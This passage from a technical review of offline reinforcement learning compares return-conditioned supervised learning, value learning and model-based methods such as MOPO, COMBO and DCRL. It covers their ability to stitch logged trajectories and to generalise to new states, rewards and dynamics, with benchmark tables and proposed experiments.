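Decision Transformer rewrites each logged trajectory as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end, so it is 0 throughout Log 1 and 10 throughout Log 2. A Transformer learns to predict each logged action from everything before it in the sequence. When the policy runs, the user sets a high target return, and the target falls by each reward the agent receives.

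Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, study the wider family, which includes simpler networks that see only the current state and the target. With unlimited data, such a policy chooses action a in state s with probability

β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

where R is the target return, β is the behaviour policy and P(R | s, a) is how often the return R followed action a in the log. At m in Case A, with both exits equally common and a target of 10, the exit to g gets 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1.

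The trouble starts one step earlier, at s0. No logged trajectory from s0 earned 10, so the formula divides by zero and the network has to extrapolate. It may still choose the right action, because s0 has only one logged action and a network whose only inputs are the current state and the target will probably repeat that action whatever the target. If it does, the agent reaches m with a target of 10 and goes to g. Decision Transformer's input also includes the earlier state s0, and every logged sequence that begins with s0 and m continues to x. With enough such sequences, it learns to go to x.

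With a second action at s0, return conditioning no longer succeeds by luck. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexample, half the trajectories from s0 go to m, half go elsewhere, and all earn nothing. With a target of 0, the policy picks m only half the time and then copies the logged move to x. With a target of 10, the logged returns give no basis for preferring either action at s0. Q-learning avoids this problem because it gives the action leading to m a value of 9.

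They also tested this with neural networks, on a simulated point that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The first log contained trajectories that went up from the start and others that went from the left side to the goal. The simple network did almost as well as value learning there, by following the usual behaviour until it reached the trajectories that led to the goal, while Decision Transformer failed completely. The second log added trajectories that went right from the start, and the simple network failed too. TD3+BC also struggled on the second log, so bootstrapping does not guarantee success.

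One fix is to correct the target return during the run. *DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate value function to estimate the return the agent can still achieve, and uses it to adjust the target at junctions. On suboptimal data from many robot tasks, the method improved on the previous best by 13.34 per cent, although it also changes how the Transformer receives examples of each task. The value function learns by bootstrapping, which Decision Transformer was meant to avoid.

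### When a target return is enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under two main conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, meaning that each action has its usual reward and next state except with probability at most ε. And from every starting state, at least a share α of the logged trajectories must earn the target return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and tasks last H steps, then with a suitable target the shortfall from the best possible return is at most

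ε(1/α + 3)H².

With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.3 out of a possible 10. With α = 0.01, the bound is 10.3, which is uninformative. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the policy is optimal as long as the log contains the best possible return from every start. In Case A, however, α is 0 for a target of 10, so the coverage condition excludes the kind of case that stitching is supposed to handle.

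Random rewards cause a different failure. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, and a gamble gives 1 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles, because only the gamble has ever produced that return, and it averages 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 would fix this example, but changing the target return does not always help. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and a bad one does so once in ten, but the behaviour policy chose the bad action 90 per cent of the time. Half of the trajectories with a return of 1 then took each action. A policy conditioned on that return therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always taking the good action would average 0.9.

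Even when returns don't depend on luck, high returns can be too rare to learn from. In another constructed example, with H steps, only target returns above H/2 indicate the better of two branches. A dataset needs on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories to contain such a return, or ten billion for a 20-step task. Value learning needs only the individual transitions to be in the dataset.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same effect with a random walk around a goal, where the reward was 1 inside the goal and −1 in a surrounding ring. The ring was larger than the goal, so hardly any trajectory had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, these policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

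### Plain supervised learning on D4RL

Supervised learning looked much better on benchmarks. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network with two layers of 1,024 units to copy logged actions, given either the average future reward or a goal state. The table shows average normalised scores. "Best cloned" means cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories or, in AntMaze, only the successful ones.

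| Logs | Cloning | Best cloned | Conservative Q-learning | Decision Transformer | Given a return | Given a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (6) | 16.7 | 41.4 | 50.6 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Locomotion (12) | 39.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 54.7 | – |
| Kitchen (3) | 51.5 | 36.7 | 48.2 | – | 1.0 | 54.0 |

Goal-conditioned supervised learning beat conservative Q-learning in both suites where Emmons and colleagues tried it. The size of its lead in AntMaze depends on which conservative Q-learning scores one uses. Emmons and colleagues' own runs averaged only 11.4, but the comparison above uses the published scores. They did not include implicit Q-learning, whose published AntMaze scores average 63.0 on an earlier version of the logs.

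Conditioning the policy on a goal instead of return doubled the AntMaze score and raised the kitchen score from 1.0 to 54.0. Emmons and colleagues speculate that a goal's position helps the network generalise across space. Goal conditioning also requires knowing what the reward is for, while the value-learning methods receive only samples of the reward.

These results are weak evidence of stitching because D4RL's maze tests seldom require it. Ghugare and colleagues add that the robot's direction in the logged data depends largely on its position. In the top row of the smallest maze, for instance, it always moves right. A policy can therefore do well while making little use of its goal.

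In the locomotion tasks, the networks behaved as though copying a subset of the log. On the Walker2d log that mixes medium and expert data, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70 and a target of 110 about 105. The achieved returns matched the two groups of trajectories in the log, with nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues chose the target separately for each task, and acknowledge that doing so without a simulator is an open problem. On the random logs, which contain little good behaviour to copy, return conditioning averaged 3.8 and conservative Q-learning 10.1.

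Value learning does not always perform better, though. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned policies could outperform it when trained on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen. With 5,000 expert trajectories, the performance of value learning recovered.

### Training on pairs from different trajectories

Ghugare and colleagues built mazes in which no logged trajectory crosses from one region to another. Decision Transformer and the network from *RvS* both performed poorly in them. Ten times as much data barely improved Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

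The few successes may have been accidents. In one tiny environment with two logged routes, ten copies of Decision Transformer learned from the same log. Three reached the unseen goal because they ignored the goal and always took the same action in the starting state, which happened to be the right one. The other seven ignored the state. When Ghugare and colleagues varied the logged behaviour so that the right action depended on the goal, all ten copies failed.

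Their remedy changes the training examples and leaves the learning method alone:

1. Group all logged states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Draw a logged state and action, with a later state of the same trajectory as the goal.
3. Half the time, pick another state from the goal's cluster, which may lie on a different trajectory.
4. Replace the goal with a state that comes later on that second trajectory.

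In Case A, the original example might be the step from s0 to m with m as the goal. The cluster also contains the visit to m in Log 2, where g comes later. The new example trains the policy to move from s0 towards m when the goal is g. Log 2 already contains the next step, so the policy gets from s0 to g without a value function.

On new datasets for six mazes, this augmentation improved the goal-conditioned network in five. It also improved that network on all four tasks with camera images, and Decision Transformer on three of them. In one of these four tasks, which was return-conditioned, each logged policy collected one of two keys and the test required collecting both. The largest improvement across all ten environments was about 2.5-fold.

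Clustering needs a sensible distance measure, because a cluster that spans a wall can produce an impossible pair. A version that clustered the maze states by position alone did even better, but it requires knowing which coordinates matter. Ghugare and colleagues prove that, if nearby states are about equally easy to reach, one replacement approximates a policy that changes trajectories once. OGBench's longest tasks can need eight segments, so success would still depend heavily on the network generalising. The method also does not rank routes, so if the log contains both a short route and a detour from s0 to g, the policy learns both in proportion to how often each occurs in training.

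### Bellman completeness and rollouts

Supervised learning has a theoretical advantage that does not appear in Case A, because it avoids a condition that Q-learning needs. Q-learning fits its network to a new target at each round. To do so exactly, the network must be able to represent the target computed from any Q-function it can represent. This condition, called Bellman completeness, is stronger than being able to represent the optimal Q-function. A larger network may not satisfy it, because each additional Q-function it can represent adds another target it must represent.

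Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, construct environments where temporal-difference learning needs a much larger network than a return-conditioned policy does. The optimal Q-function is simple, but the rewards vary irregularly from state to state. If Q starts at 0 everywhere, the first target is the reward function, so the Q-network's hidden layer has to grow in proportion to the number of states. A return-conditioned policy needs only a fixed number of hidden units, provided that the dataset contains expert trajectories.

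Zhou and colleagues prove that return conditioning can fail without expert trajectories, even if the dataset covers every action in every state. Their proof applies to policies that see only the current state and the target return. Two environments with different rewards can produce the same states, actions and returns-to-go, so such a policy must be wrong in at least one of them.

MBRCSL generates trajectories that are missing from the dataset. It learns a dynamics model and clones the behaviour policy, then rolls out the cloned policy in the model for whole episodes. It keeps the rollouts whose predicted return exceeds the best return in the dataset, and trains a return-conditioned policy on them. All of the training is supervised, so the method doesn't need Bellman completeness.

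In Case A, the clone goes from s0 to m and then, half the time, to g. The selection rule, taken literally, would discard the rollouts that reach g, because Log 2 already has a return of 10 from a different starting state. Comparing each rollout with the best return from its own starting state would fix this. The same problem arises in the robot-arm tasks below, where success gives a reward of 1 and some logged trajectories already succeed, so Zhou and colleagues presumably used a looser rule there.

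In the maze dataset used to test MBRCSL, half the trajectories reached the goal by a detour and half stopped partway along the direct route. The best return in the dataset was 71.8. MBRCSL averaged 91.5, MOPO 77.9 with a standard deviation of 41.9 over four runs, Decision Transformer 57.2 and conservative Q-learning 34.8. The robot-arm datasets contained the two halves of each task in separate trajectories.

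| Task | MBRCSL | Conservative Q-learning | Decision Transformer | Cloned behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Open drawer, then grasp | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Unblock drawer, then grasp | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.61 |

Plain cloning already joined the halves quite often in the drawer tasks (last column). Rollouts and selection helped a lot on the first task but little on the third.

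Instead of bootstrapping, MBRCSL samples rollouts and relies on chance to find a good route. If a good route requires the right exit at ten junctions and the cloned policy takes the right exit half the time at each, about one rollout in a thousand finds it. Errors also compound over full-length rollouts. Zhou and colleagues leave stochastic environments and larger tasks as open problems.

### Is it the algorithm or the size of the network?

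Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods on a grid where an agent moves boxes to target squares. In one setting, agents trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and were tested on moving them to the diagonal quarter. With one box, a Q-learning agent was almost perfect on the test, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse than in training. With four boxes, Q-learning's score also fell to 0. The agents sometimes carried one box to the final quarter too early, which put them in a combination of positions they had never seen.

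In the other setting, some boxes started on their targets during training but none did in the test. The agent could solve the test without leaving familiar states. Contrastive reinforcement learning, a Monte Carlo method, still did well when training had required moving only three of the four boxes. Larger value networks narrowed the remaining gap between training and test for both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice between the two.

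The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Bortkiewicz and colleagues varied network size only in the second setting, where Monte Carlo methods already did well, and not in the diagonal setting, where Q-learning had its clearest advantage. Their agents also collected 500 million transitions while learning, so exploration affected the results. Ghugare and colleagues used fixed logs and saw no benefit from a deeper network. But they enlarged an imitation policy, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged a value network, so both findings may be right.

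### Recursive values in the giant humanoid maze

The most striking recent score for Monte Carlo learning comes from Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. Their method, DCRL, learns V(s, g), which is γ raised to the number of steps from s to g. If a logged trajectory passes through w on the way, then

V(s, g) = V(s, w) · V(w, g).

DCRL repeatedly halves a trajectory segment until only single steps remain, each worth γ. It trains the shortest pieces first and then the longer ones made from them. For eight steps and γ = 0.9, the last update multiplies two values of 0.656 to get 0.43. A segment of 1,024 steps needs 10 levels of halving, while one-step updates need a chain of about 1,000. Training the long pieces first lowered success in the giant humanoid maze from 93 to 18 per cent.

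This recursion learns only how long the logged route took. To combine routes from different trajectories, Jeon and Lee add a second loss that bootstraps over several steps towards goals drawn from anywhere in the log and favours shorter routes. Removing this loss reduced average success on ten OGBench environments from 68 to 45 per cent, and removing the recursion reduced it to 39 per cent. DCRL is therefore not an example of stitching without bootstrapping. It also assumes a deterministic environment, since the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

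| Task | One-step TD | Multi-step TD | Monte Carlo | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 42 | 93 |
| 4 × 5 button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 47 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 × 6 button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 37 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

In the humanoid maze, Monte Carlo learning beat one-step TD learning by 76 points. Multi-step TD learning, which also bootstraps, came within one point of Monte Carlo. The gap therefore reflects the horizon problem rather than how well either method joins trajectories.

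It is also unclear whether this log requires stitching. The dataset's name, humanoidmaze-giant-1B, does not show whether it contains OGBench's long "navigate" runs or its short "stitch" runs. The scores suggest long runs, because contrastive learning failed completely on the short runs in OGBench's giant ant maze, and a Monte Carlo score of 79 would be surprising if no logged trajectory went most of the way to the goal. But a billion transitions might also let a network generalise across short runs, so the score alone is not conclusive.

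The ranking reverses on the four-cube task, where Monte Carlo scores 1 per cent and one-step TD scores 20 per cent. One would expect this if few logged trajectories rearrange all four cubes. Still, hierarchical methods did better than DCRL there, and Jeon and Lee note that task length cannot be the only difficulty.

### What would settle the question

Stitching does not strictly require temporal-difference learning, because goal augmentation and MBRCSL both join trajectories without it. Each adds its own way of carrying information from one trajectory to another. It is still unknown whether a large enough network can stitch from a fixed log without such an addition.

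Researchers could test whether stitching requires temporal-difference learning by training the same value network on two kinds of log, one with trajectories that cover the test routes and one with only short trajectories that share junctions. On each log, they would vary only the value target, using the full logged return, multi-step bootstrapping, or one-step bootstrapping. They would use the same method to turn values into actions throughout, since a better method could hide a poor value function.

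If bootstrapping is necessary, Monte Carlo learning should fail on the short runs at every network size, even where it matches multi-step learning on the long ones. If a larger network can replace bootstrapping, the gap between the two methods should close as the network grows. Including goal augmentation in the comparison would show how much of any gap comes from missing start-goal pairs. Random outcomes would also be worth testing, since methods that avoid bootstrapping have mostly succeeded in deterministic environments.

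## How far beyond the data does each method work?

A policy can face four kinds of shift. It may have to join logged states in an order that no trajectory contains, as in Cases A and B, or pass through states that no trajectory visited, as in Case C. The reward may change, for example to 10 at x and 0 at g, which makes the logged rewards wrong but leaves the logged transitions correct. The dynamics may also change, and then the logged transitions are wrong too.

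Most of the evidence on new combinations comes from mazes. The evidence on new states and new rewards starts with two tests that Yu, Thomas and colleagues designed for MOPO. Both tests change the reward in a way that should push the policy into new states.

### Jumping and running at an angle

For each test, Yu, Thomas and colleagues trained a soft actor-critic agent online for a million steps to run forwards as fast as possible, and kept all of its experience as the dataset. They then recalculated the rewards in that dataset for a different task.

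In halfcheetah-jump, the two-legged HalfCheetah has to jump while it runs. The old reward is forward speed, capped at 3, minus a small cost for effort. The new one adds 15 times the height of the body above its starting point, so rising by 0.2 earns as much as running at the top rewarded speed. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot has to run 30 degrees to one side. The new reward is

v_x · cos 30° + v_y · sin 30° − effort,

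where v_x is forward speed and v_y is sideways speed. A robot that keeps running straight ahead still earns 87 per cent of its old speed reward, so this test requires a much smaller change in behaviour.

The table gives average returns, with standard deviations across training runs (six for MOPO, three for the other methods). BEAR, BRAC-p and BRAC-v are model-free methods that keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy.

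| | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|
| Average logged return | −1022.6 | 866.7 |
| Best logged return | 1808.6 | 2311.9 |
| MOPO | 4016.6 ± 144 | 2530.9 ± 137 |
| MBPO (no penalty) | 2971.4 ± 1262 | 13.6 ± 66 |
| Soft actor-critic | −3588.2 ± 1436 | −966.4 ± 778 |
| BEAR | 16.8 ± 60 | 1658.2 ± 16 |
| BRAC-p | 1069.9 ± 232 | 1806.7 ± 265 |
| BRAC-v | 871 ± 41 | 2333 ± 139 |

On the jumping task, MOPO earned more than twice the best logged return, a lead of about 15 standard deviations. On ant-angle, it beat the best logged return by 219, or 1.6 standard deviations, and BRAC-v by 198, or about two standard errors with so few runs. Yu, Thomas and colleagues conclude that model-free methods cannot outperform the best logged trajectory, but BRAC-v's average return on ant-angle is slightly higher than that trajectory's.

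The algorithm also differed from the one run on D4RL. In both tests, the rollouts used random actions because these worked better than the policy's own, probably by reaching more unfamiliar states.

The penalty mattered far more on the jumping and ant-angle tasks than on D4RL's HalfCheetah medium-replay log, where it hardly changed the average return. Without it, MOPO averaged −980.8 on the jumping task, with a standard deviation of 5,625, and 18.6 on ant-angle. A penalty based on disagreement between the networks gave 3577.3 on the jumping task and 2256.0 on ant-angle. The ant-angle result is below the best logged return, so MOPO's small lead over that return depends on the choice of penalty. Penalising the model's true error, which only the simulator can supply, gave 3818.6 on the jumping task, no better than MOPO's own heuristic penalty.

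Harder angles show where MOPO stops working:

| Angle | Average logged return | Best logged return | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1105.5 | 3168.7 | 2571.3 ± 598.1 |
| 60° | 846.7 | 1953.7 | 840.5 ± 1103.7 |
| 90° | −901.6 | 838.8 | −503.2 ± 803.4 |

Yu, Thomas and colleagues count the 45-degree test as a success, although MOPO's return is 19 per cent below the best logged one. They attribute the failures at 60 and 90 degrees to tasks that need states entirely outside the log. However, the tests apparently did not all use the same log, so the angle may not be the only difference between them. The speed reward at 45 degrees is only 3.5 per cent more than the average of those at 30 and 60 degrees, so in a single log the best return at 45 degrees could not be far above both of the others, as the reported one is.

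On a simulator of HIV treatment, where the actions are doses of two drugs, MOPO's average return was 13,485, below the 15,986 of the best logged trajectory. An online agent reached 25,716, which shows that much better treatment policies existed.

### Later repetitions

In the COMBO paper, Yu, Kumar and colleagues reused both tasks and added one with a robot arm. The arm's data came from policies that had learned to open a door, and the new reward was for closing it.

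| Method | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle | Closing a door (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best logged trajectory | 1808.6 | 2311.9 | 100 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 741.1 | 2473.4 | 36.7 |
| MOReL | 3228.7 | 2660.3 | 42.9 |
| MOPO | 4016.6 | 2530.9 | 65.8 |
| COMBO | 5308.7 | 2776.9 | 98.3 |

Conservative Q-learning, which uses no model, beat the best logged return on ant-angle and came within 58 points of MOPO, so ant-angle is poor evidence that a policy needs a model to go beyond its data. The jumping task is better evidence, since conservative Q-learning earned less than half the best logged return there. In the door task, some logged trajectories already closed the door, so a method could have succeeded by finding and copying them.

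The MOPO scores in that table are the original ones. In *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) reran MOPO on the jumping task and got 4411.8 with a standard deviation of 642.9, which supports the original result. They also built a harder version, with logged data only from a random policy and a larger reward penalty for unhealthy robot states. MOPO averaged −1881.8 on it, and they describe its policy as too conservative to run.

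ORPO trains two policies in the model. The exploring policy receives a bonus for uncertainty, so it looks for unfamiliar states. ORPO then replaces the bonus with a penalty and trains the final policy on the same transitions, along with the logged data and ordinary rollouts. A step with a reward of 2 and an uncertainty term of 1 would give the exploring policy 3 and the final policy 1. ORPO scored 5218.0 on the jumping task and 4867.9 on the harder version. These scores suggest that MOPO failed on the harder version partly because its rollouts seldom reached the useful states, not only because of its penalty.

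Exploring in the model can also be wasteful. In Hopper, unusual actions soon make the robot fall, which ends the episode. ORPO scored 9.2 on Hopper's random log, while MOPO scored 31.7.

### What a model can know where there is no data

Ni and colleagues point out that a log shows how the environment behaves only at the logged state-action pairs. Models that match the log at those pairs can predict anything elsewhere. Which of these models training produces depends on the network's design, but training usually favours one that continues the logged pattern smoothly.

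A model's extrapolation beyond the data is often right. HalfCheetah's mechanics are the same at heights it has never reached, which probably explains how a model could help it jump higher than in any logged trajectory. But the model could not learn from the log about a ceiling above the highest logged jump.

An ensemble does not remove this limit, because its networks can agree on a wrong prediction outside the data. Suppose a robot's log covers positions 0 to 4 in a corridor, and a certain action always moves it forward by 1. Three networks predict that the action will take it from position 5 to 5.99, 6.00 and 6.01. But a wall at 5.5 stops the robot, so the predictions are off by about 0.5 while their spread is only about 0.01. The networks learned from the same data in the same way, so they share the mistake. Their disagreement reflects how much the predictions can vary after training,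 which can be much less than the range of outcomes consistent with the log.

Ensemble disagreement works better when the networks have no pattern to extend beyond the data. In the slot-machine example of Ni and colleagues, the ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times larger for the untried machine than for the logged one. One machine's payouts don't determine the other's, so the networks' predictions differed. The laws of motion are much more regular, and networks can agree in extending a pattern that holds only within the data.

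Yu, Kumar and colleagues found that MOPO's uncertainty measure predicted the model's errors poorly on the jumping and angled-running tasks. MOPO still succeeded at jumping, so a rough penalty can be enough when the model generalises well.

### Changed dynamics

*Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (Ball, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained MOPO on one HalfCheetah log, then tested it on robots with different mass and damping (the resistance in the joints). Each was multiplied by factors between 0.25 and 1.75, which gave 49 combinations. MOPO's return was about 6,400 with the original body, but with some combinations it fell below 1,000, at which the robot hardly moves forward.

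Their remedy varies the dynamics during training. Whenever the algorithm draws a transition from s to s′ for a policy update, it picks a random factor z for every coordinate of the state and replaces the next state with

s + z · (s′ − s).

If a coordinate moves from 5 to 5.1 and z is 1.1, scaling the change gives a new value of 5.11. Scaling the next state itself would give 5.61, a movement of 0.61, which is about six times the original. Ball and colleagues tried scaling the next state, and it helped less than scaling the change. Scaling both the current and the next state made the policy worse than plain MOPO.

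The policy also receives z as an input, so it can learn to act differently under different dynamics. In the real environment z is unknown, so a linear model learns during the episode to predict how the state changes. Dividing its predicted change by the original model's gives an estimate of z. If the original model predicts that a joint will move by 0.10 and the linear model predicts 0.08, the estimate is 0.8. The linear model became accurate in fewer than 100 steps, and the method needs no rewards at test time.

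The table shows average returns over all the changed bodies, 49 for HalfCheetah and 25 for Walker2d.

| Log | HalfCheetah, MOPO | HalfCheetah, varied dynamics | Walker2d, MOPO | Walker2d, varied dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2303 | 2818 | 569 | 706 |
| Medium | 2954 | 2967 | 1477 | 1614 |
| Medium-replay | 3447 | 3948 | 946 | 1317 |
| Medium-expert | 1590 | 2885 | 1062 | 2521 |

Five of the eight improvements are statistically significant. The largest are on the medium-expert logs, and there is almost no improvement on the medium logs. The method also helped when the body's mass and damping dropped at step 500 of an episode. MOPO's performance collapsed, while the new policy's performance dipped and then rose above its level before the change.

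It helped less when two of the ant's legs were crippled, raising the return only from 700 to 795. On HalfCheetah with larger or smaller limbs, estimating z gave lower returns than leaving it at 1 throughout. Ball and colleagues suggest that scaling may not be able to imitate such changes, or that the changes are too complicated for a linear model.

Scaling the movements is the researchers' guess, because a log from one body contains no information about how other bodies would move. The method works to the extent that this guess matches the real change. A heavier torso roughly fits the guess, but a new obstacle would not. The comparisons include only MOPO, so they don't show how well value learning or trajectory planning would work under the same changes.

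### Environments the log does not cover

Sometimes a log covers several environments and the policy has to work in others of the same kind, such as new levels of a game. The drop in return from the logged environments to the new ones is called the generalisation gap. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mediratta and others that found current offline methods generalise poorly to new environments.

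Weltevrede and colleagues argue that uneven pessimism causes this, whereas researchers have often blamed pessimism in general. In their example, a two-joint arm has to reach the centre of a circle. Its shoulder sits at one of four places on the circle during training and anywhere on the circle in the test. Rotating the whole scene does not change which action is best, so the learned values should not change either.

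Suppose two actions are truly worth 10 and 8 at every shoulder position. Lowering both values by 100 gives −90 and −92, so the policy still picks the better action at every position. Lowering only the first value by 3 at one position reverses the order there. Penalties too small to reverse the order at any logged position can still vary between positions, and the network may extend that variation to positions in between. Offline logs tend to cause uneven penalties because they cover some positions better than others, and the usual methods lower values where coverage is thin.

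Weltevrede and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily large penalty does no harm if it respects the symmetry and leaves a large enough gap between the best action and the rest, but that a much milder penalty can fail in new environments if it breaks the symmetry. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks and a policy that is already optimal in the training environments. In an experiment on the arm with ordinary networks, the return stayed near the optimum with symmetric values, even when the penalty was ten times the maximum return. With asymmetric values, the return fell as the penalty grew.

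Their remedy is to make the policy choose the same action in rotated copies of a state during policy extraction. With both implicit and conservative Q-learning, this improved generalisation more than adding rotated copies to the dataset did. The method requires knowing the symmetry beforehand.

Results on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, are more general but less complete. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), one of the few direct comparisons, reports that agents trained in a learned world model beat offline methods on unseen levels of all seven games it tested, with three training runs per game. The number of logged levels probably matters too. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found limited generalisation from 200 levels and a generalisation gap that narrowed with more levels. Its agents learned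 online with the help of logged demonstrations, so this is only indirect evidence about fixed logs.

### An hour of data from a real robot

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies MOPO's idea to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The model reads the last 32 steps of observations and actions, and five output networks each predict the next observation. The variance between the five predictions is the penalty. The policy trains in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement.

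The predictions' error and variance grew together along a rollout. This is encouraging, though some of the agreement may only reflect that both grow with time. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, and a weight of 1.0 worked. With 0.5 or less, policies did well in the model but collided or failed to walk outside it. With 2.0 or more, the robot stood still or hardly moved.

Li, Krause and Hutter recorded about an hour of walking, or 180,000 transitions, on the real robot while an existing controller followed random speed commands inside a safety boundary. They trained a new policy on this data and ran it on the robot. They describe it as the first walking policy trained entirely on offline data using a learned model and then run on hardware.

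The result gives little evidence of how well the method works beyond the data. The controller that produced the log could already walk, and the log contains no falls or collisions, so the model had to be accurate only in a narrow range of situations. According to the paper's appendix, the penalty kept the policy in that range, but this was not enough for fully stable learning. The real log also lacked the foot-contact records needed to calculate the reward. Li, Krause and Hutter suggest adding simulated data with contact records, but this would require the simulator that the method was meant to replace.

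### The five views compared

In the table, E marks a cell that rests on experiments, and A marks one that rests on argument from how the methods work.

| Family | New combinations | New states | New reward | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning on the log | E: 67% success with short logged runs in a large ant maze | E: below the best logged return when jumping | E: beats the best logged return when running at an angle, not when jumping | A: learns from transitions that are now wrong |
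| Single learned steps | E: new links raise the score on Walker2d medium | A: almost none, since links end in logged states | A: can search for links again with the new rewards | A: the actions lead somewhere else |
| Short bridges | E: ASTRO doubles success in a large ant maze | E: a few steps, as in NEEDLE's recovery from failed attempts | A: can build new bridges | A: the check on each bridge uses the old dynamics |
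| Training in a learned model | E: beats the best logged return in a maze, but with large variation between runs | E: works for jumping, fails at 60 and 90 degrees | E: works for jumping and closing a door | E: large losses, partly recovered by varying the dynamics |
| Whole generated trajectories | E: CompDiffuser succeeds 65% of the time in a giant ant maze | A: the network may fill short gaps | E: Diffuser handles new goals and block arrangements | A: replanning can correct small errors |

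Only the learned-model row has experiments in every column, partly because researchers working on model-based methods designed the tests of new states and dynamics. The other rows might look better or worse if their methods were given the same tests.

The new-reward column also combines two situations. MOPO needs the new reward before training and has to train again for each task, whereas Diffuser can use the same trained model for a new goal. In zero-shot offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on the log before it receives the reward. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) tests one simulated walker on standing, walking, running and flipping.

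Data quality matters too, since NEUBAY, for example, compared better with other methods on poor or varied logs than on narrow ones.

### What the benchmarks can show

D4RL's locomotion datasets are the most common evidence for these methods, but they probably require little stitching, since cloning the best trajectories does almost as well on them as implicit Q-learning. Running also repeats one short movement hundreds of times, so a policy needs to learn one good stride and keep repeating it, whereas in a maze it needs to find a route through different places.

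The simulators also make learned models look better than they would elsewhere. In a deterministic simulator, one recorded transition shows exactly what an action does in that state. If an action succeeded 60 per cent of the time, a single record would show only a success or a failure, and an estimate of the success rate from ten records would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A log of continuous states rarely contains the same state twice, so the model would have to average over similar states. Deterministic benchmarks also favour methods that attribute lucky outcomes to the chosen actions, such as Trajectory Stitching and Decision Diffuser.

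D4RL's simulated robots also provide their full state without measurement errors, and the test environment is the one that produced the log. ANYmal's model needed a history of observations, and the missing contact records still caused problems. The results on changed bodies show how much MOPO's scores depend on the log and the test having the same dynamics.

### Separating stitching from extrapolation

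MOPO's tests compare a policy with the best logged trajectory. A policy can beat that trajectory by extrapolating or by joining pieces of logged trajectories. In Case A, the only logged trajectory from s0 earns 0, while the best combination of logged steps earns 9. Even the large margin on the jumping task therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from new states.

A better comparison would be with the best return achievable through logged states alone. Researchers could compute it by running value iteration over the logged states, as BATS does, but using the simulator, rather than a learned model, to check which pairs of states a single action connects. That return would be 9 in Cases A and B and 0 in Case C, so a policy that earns 6.56 in Case C must have left the logged states.

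When states are real-valued, the calculation needs a distance tolerance, because StaCQ found almost no exact connections in the Walker2d medium log. Researchers would have to repeat the calculation with several tolerances and use a small log, since checking every pair among a million states would take too much computation. They could then run the trained policy and end each episode when the policy moves further than the tolerance from every logged state. A policy that only recombines logged states would keep its score, while one that extrapolates would lose much of it.

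The jumping task would be a good place to start. MOPO's best-known result is mostly stitching if the logged states alone allow a return near 4,000, and mostly extrapolation if they allow little more than 1,808.6.
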